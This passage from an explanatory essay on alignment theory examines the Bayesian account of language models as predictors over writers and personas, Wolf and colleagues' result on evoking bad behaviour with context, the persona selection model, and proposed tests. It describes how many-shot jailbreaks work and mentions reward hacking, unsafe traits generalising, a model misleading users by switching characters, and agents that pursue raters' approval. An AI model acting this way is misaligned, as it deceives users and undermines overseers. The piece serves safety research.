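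This would explain why a prompt about a malicious assistant limits the damage, since it evokes a persona far from the default. The explanation also applies to models in public use. Zhao and colleagues recount that OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a prompt for a "nerdy" persona, and that the metaphors spread to other personas, so a chatbot mentioned goblins in unrelated conversations.

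### What later context can bring back

A posterior that gives malicious writers a small share still contains them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, examined what follows from this. They write a model's distribution as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with a small weight α. Everything in the context then serves as further evidence about which component is writing:

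new odds of the ill-behaved component = old odds · P(context | ill-behaved) / P(context | well-behaved)

Suppose alignment has reduced the odds of the ill-behaved component to one in a million, and each sentence of some context is 100 times as probable under that component as under the well-behaved one. Three sentences bring the odds to even, and a fourth raises them to 100 to 1. If alignment had reduced the initial odds another thousandfold, reaching the same point would take only one and a half more sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove that if α, the weight of the ill-behaved component, is above zero and the components remain distinguishable, some context will make the model behave almost as badly as that component, and the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Adding a fixed prompt that asks for good behaviour, or choosing the best of n replies, lengthens the necessary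 context, but a long enough context still works.

RLHF can likewise make a kind of writer rare but can't eliminate it, because the posterior still gives almost every kind of writer some probability. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, uses the same reasoning to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The paper treats such a context as overwhelming evidence that the assistant complies with everything.

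The theorem depends on the strong assumptions that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved in every context and that each further sentence keeps providing evidence. Wolf and colleagues could not extract real components from a model, so in their experiments they used a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. A trained network also may not update on its context as a mixture would, and software outside the model can block a harmful reply however likely the model is to produce it.

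In their experiments, the evidence per sentence was about five times as strong in the aligned model as in the base model. RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also, unexpectedly, easier to evoke with the right context, though they present this only as a conjecture.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues developed the idea of a posterior over writers into a general account of AI assistants. In *the persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, and later training provides evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example raises the weight of the personas that would have given that reply and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution over personas, so the Assistant can vary between contexts.

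Some of the evidence comes from models that learned about a persona without demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. A description of a character and a sample of its behaviour can both be evidence about the same hidden variable, so a predictor should be able to learn from either.

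Marks and colleagues find the view that fine-tuning is simply conditioning, and that the fine-tuned model remains a pure predictor, somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also do not claim that personas explain everything an assistant does. One reason they doubt the stricter view is a test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a user's message describes one task the model tends to prefer (a question about dice) and one it tends to avoid (a plan to poison a city's water). The user says a coin toss will decide between them, and the message breaks off just before the result. The model completed the message with the result that led to the dice question 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over 50 variants of the test, it consistently favoured the preferred task, while its base model gave the two results about equal probability.

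Someone predicting a fair coin has no reason to favour either side, and the model was completing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Conditioning could still produce this result if the condition applies to the whole conversation rather than to the Assistant's character. Conversations that go well contain more lucky coin tosses, just as the high-reward transcripts in the earlier example contained mostly successful gambles. Marks and colleagues mention a similar explanation, along with the possibility that the network itself has acquired preferences or that the Assistant's traits affect other text.

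They also cite evidence that later training adds something new. Some features identified with sparse autoencoders exist only in the trained assistant, and many of these relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. In one experiment, these made up less than 1% of the features. That figure may understate how much is new, because features that training builds from scratch could be harder for current methods to interpret.

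### Behaviour that no writer explains

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss. It does not apply Bayes' rule to a list of writers, and its outcome can depend on details that the rule does not include. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models behaved unsafely in the domain of their training and in other domains. When training could change only three consecutive layers, a given increase in unsafe behaviour in the training domain came with a larger increase in other domains if those layers were early in the network. Layer depth made little difference for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. A posterior depends on the prior and the data, so it should not change with the choice of layers. A defender of the theory could answer that the restriction limits which personas the training can represent,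 but this again makes the theory harder to test.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two ways in which reinforcement learning could replace the predictor with an agent. First, a network needs some machinery for planning to predict people well, because people plan. RLHF may initially produce a prediction of a very helpful agent, but the reward does not depend on the rest of the simulation, so training may keep the planning machinery and discard everything else. Second, RLHF has to store the condition in the weights, whereas a prompt supplies it as input. If the condition is complicated, it may take less information to describe an agent with a simple goal of its own that works out what the raters want and supplies it.

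Both routes become less likely if the model has to remain good at general prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore suggests mixing pretraining text into RLHF or using a KL penalty. The usual penalty applies only to replies to the training prompts, and developers who drop it lose its protection. Zhao and colleagues tried a KL penalty designed to preserve a reference persona during reinforcement learning. It cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the models kept their gains in accuracy.

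The conditioning hypothesis is hardest to defend for models trained with long reinforcement learning. Programs that learned chess and Go from random initialisation became superhuman without any human games to imitate, so their skill can't have come from a persona in the data. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training after pretraining will give networks more opportunity to develop goal-directed behaviour outside any persona. They also cite conflicting results on how much models learn from such training today. Language models in one project struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles in another project seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

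On the other side, they argue that reusing a persona is usually the easiest way for a network to fit its training. Developers reward assistants for conversing like knowledgeable, helpful people, whom the base model can already simulate. They had not found the persona account any worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. This is their impression from using the models rather than a measurement, and they work at a company that designs its assistant as a character.

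Some cases fall between a single persona and a separate agent. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system misleads its users although neither character is dishonest. Alice or Bob could plausibly have written each reply, but no character explains why the model switches between them.

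### Experiments that could separate the views

Bayes' rule makes some predictions that need not hold for gradient descent, such as the earlier result that the order of updates does not matter. In the example with three programmers, it takes about 145 secure programs after 20 insecure ones to make the competent programmer the most probable again. Presenting the secure programs first should lead to the same posterior. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same examples in opposite orders and comparing their answers to unrelated questions. If the answers depend mostly on the most recent examples, the posterior over writers is at best a rough guide to the model's behavior.

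Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test. They found that first training a model under its default prompt made behaviours it later learned under other prompts spread more widely. But they compared models with and without this first stage instead of reversing the order of the two stages, so the extra training data could explain the result.

A second test would use training data that is surprising but gives no evidence about the writer's character. Every training answer would end with a random serial number. All kinds of writer would be equally unlikely to add one, so a Bayesian predictor would not change its estimate of the Assistant's character. Gradient descent would still make large changes to the network. If the model's honesty or the moral views it expresses also shifted, inference about writers would not be the cause.

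The most demanding test would be to predict the effects of fine-tuning in advance. Researchers could estimate P(text | c) by measuring the probability that the base model assigns to each training example after descriptions of different writers. They could then combine these estimates with the prior weights to predict which traits should spread and by how much. Wichers and colleagues' finding about prompt strength is a simple version of such a prediction, and the distances that Zhao and colleagues measured are another. Repeating the measurement at intervals during a long reinforcement learning run would show whether the predictions get worse as training moves the model away from its base.
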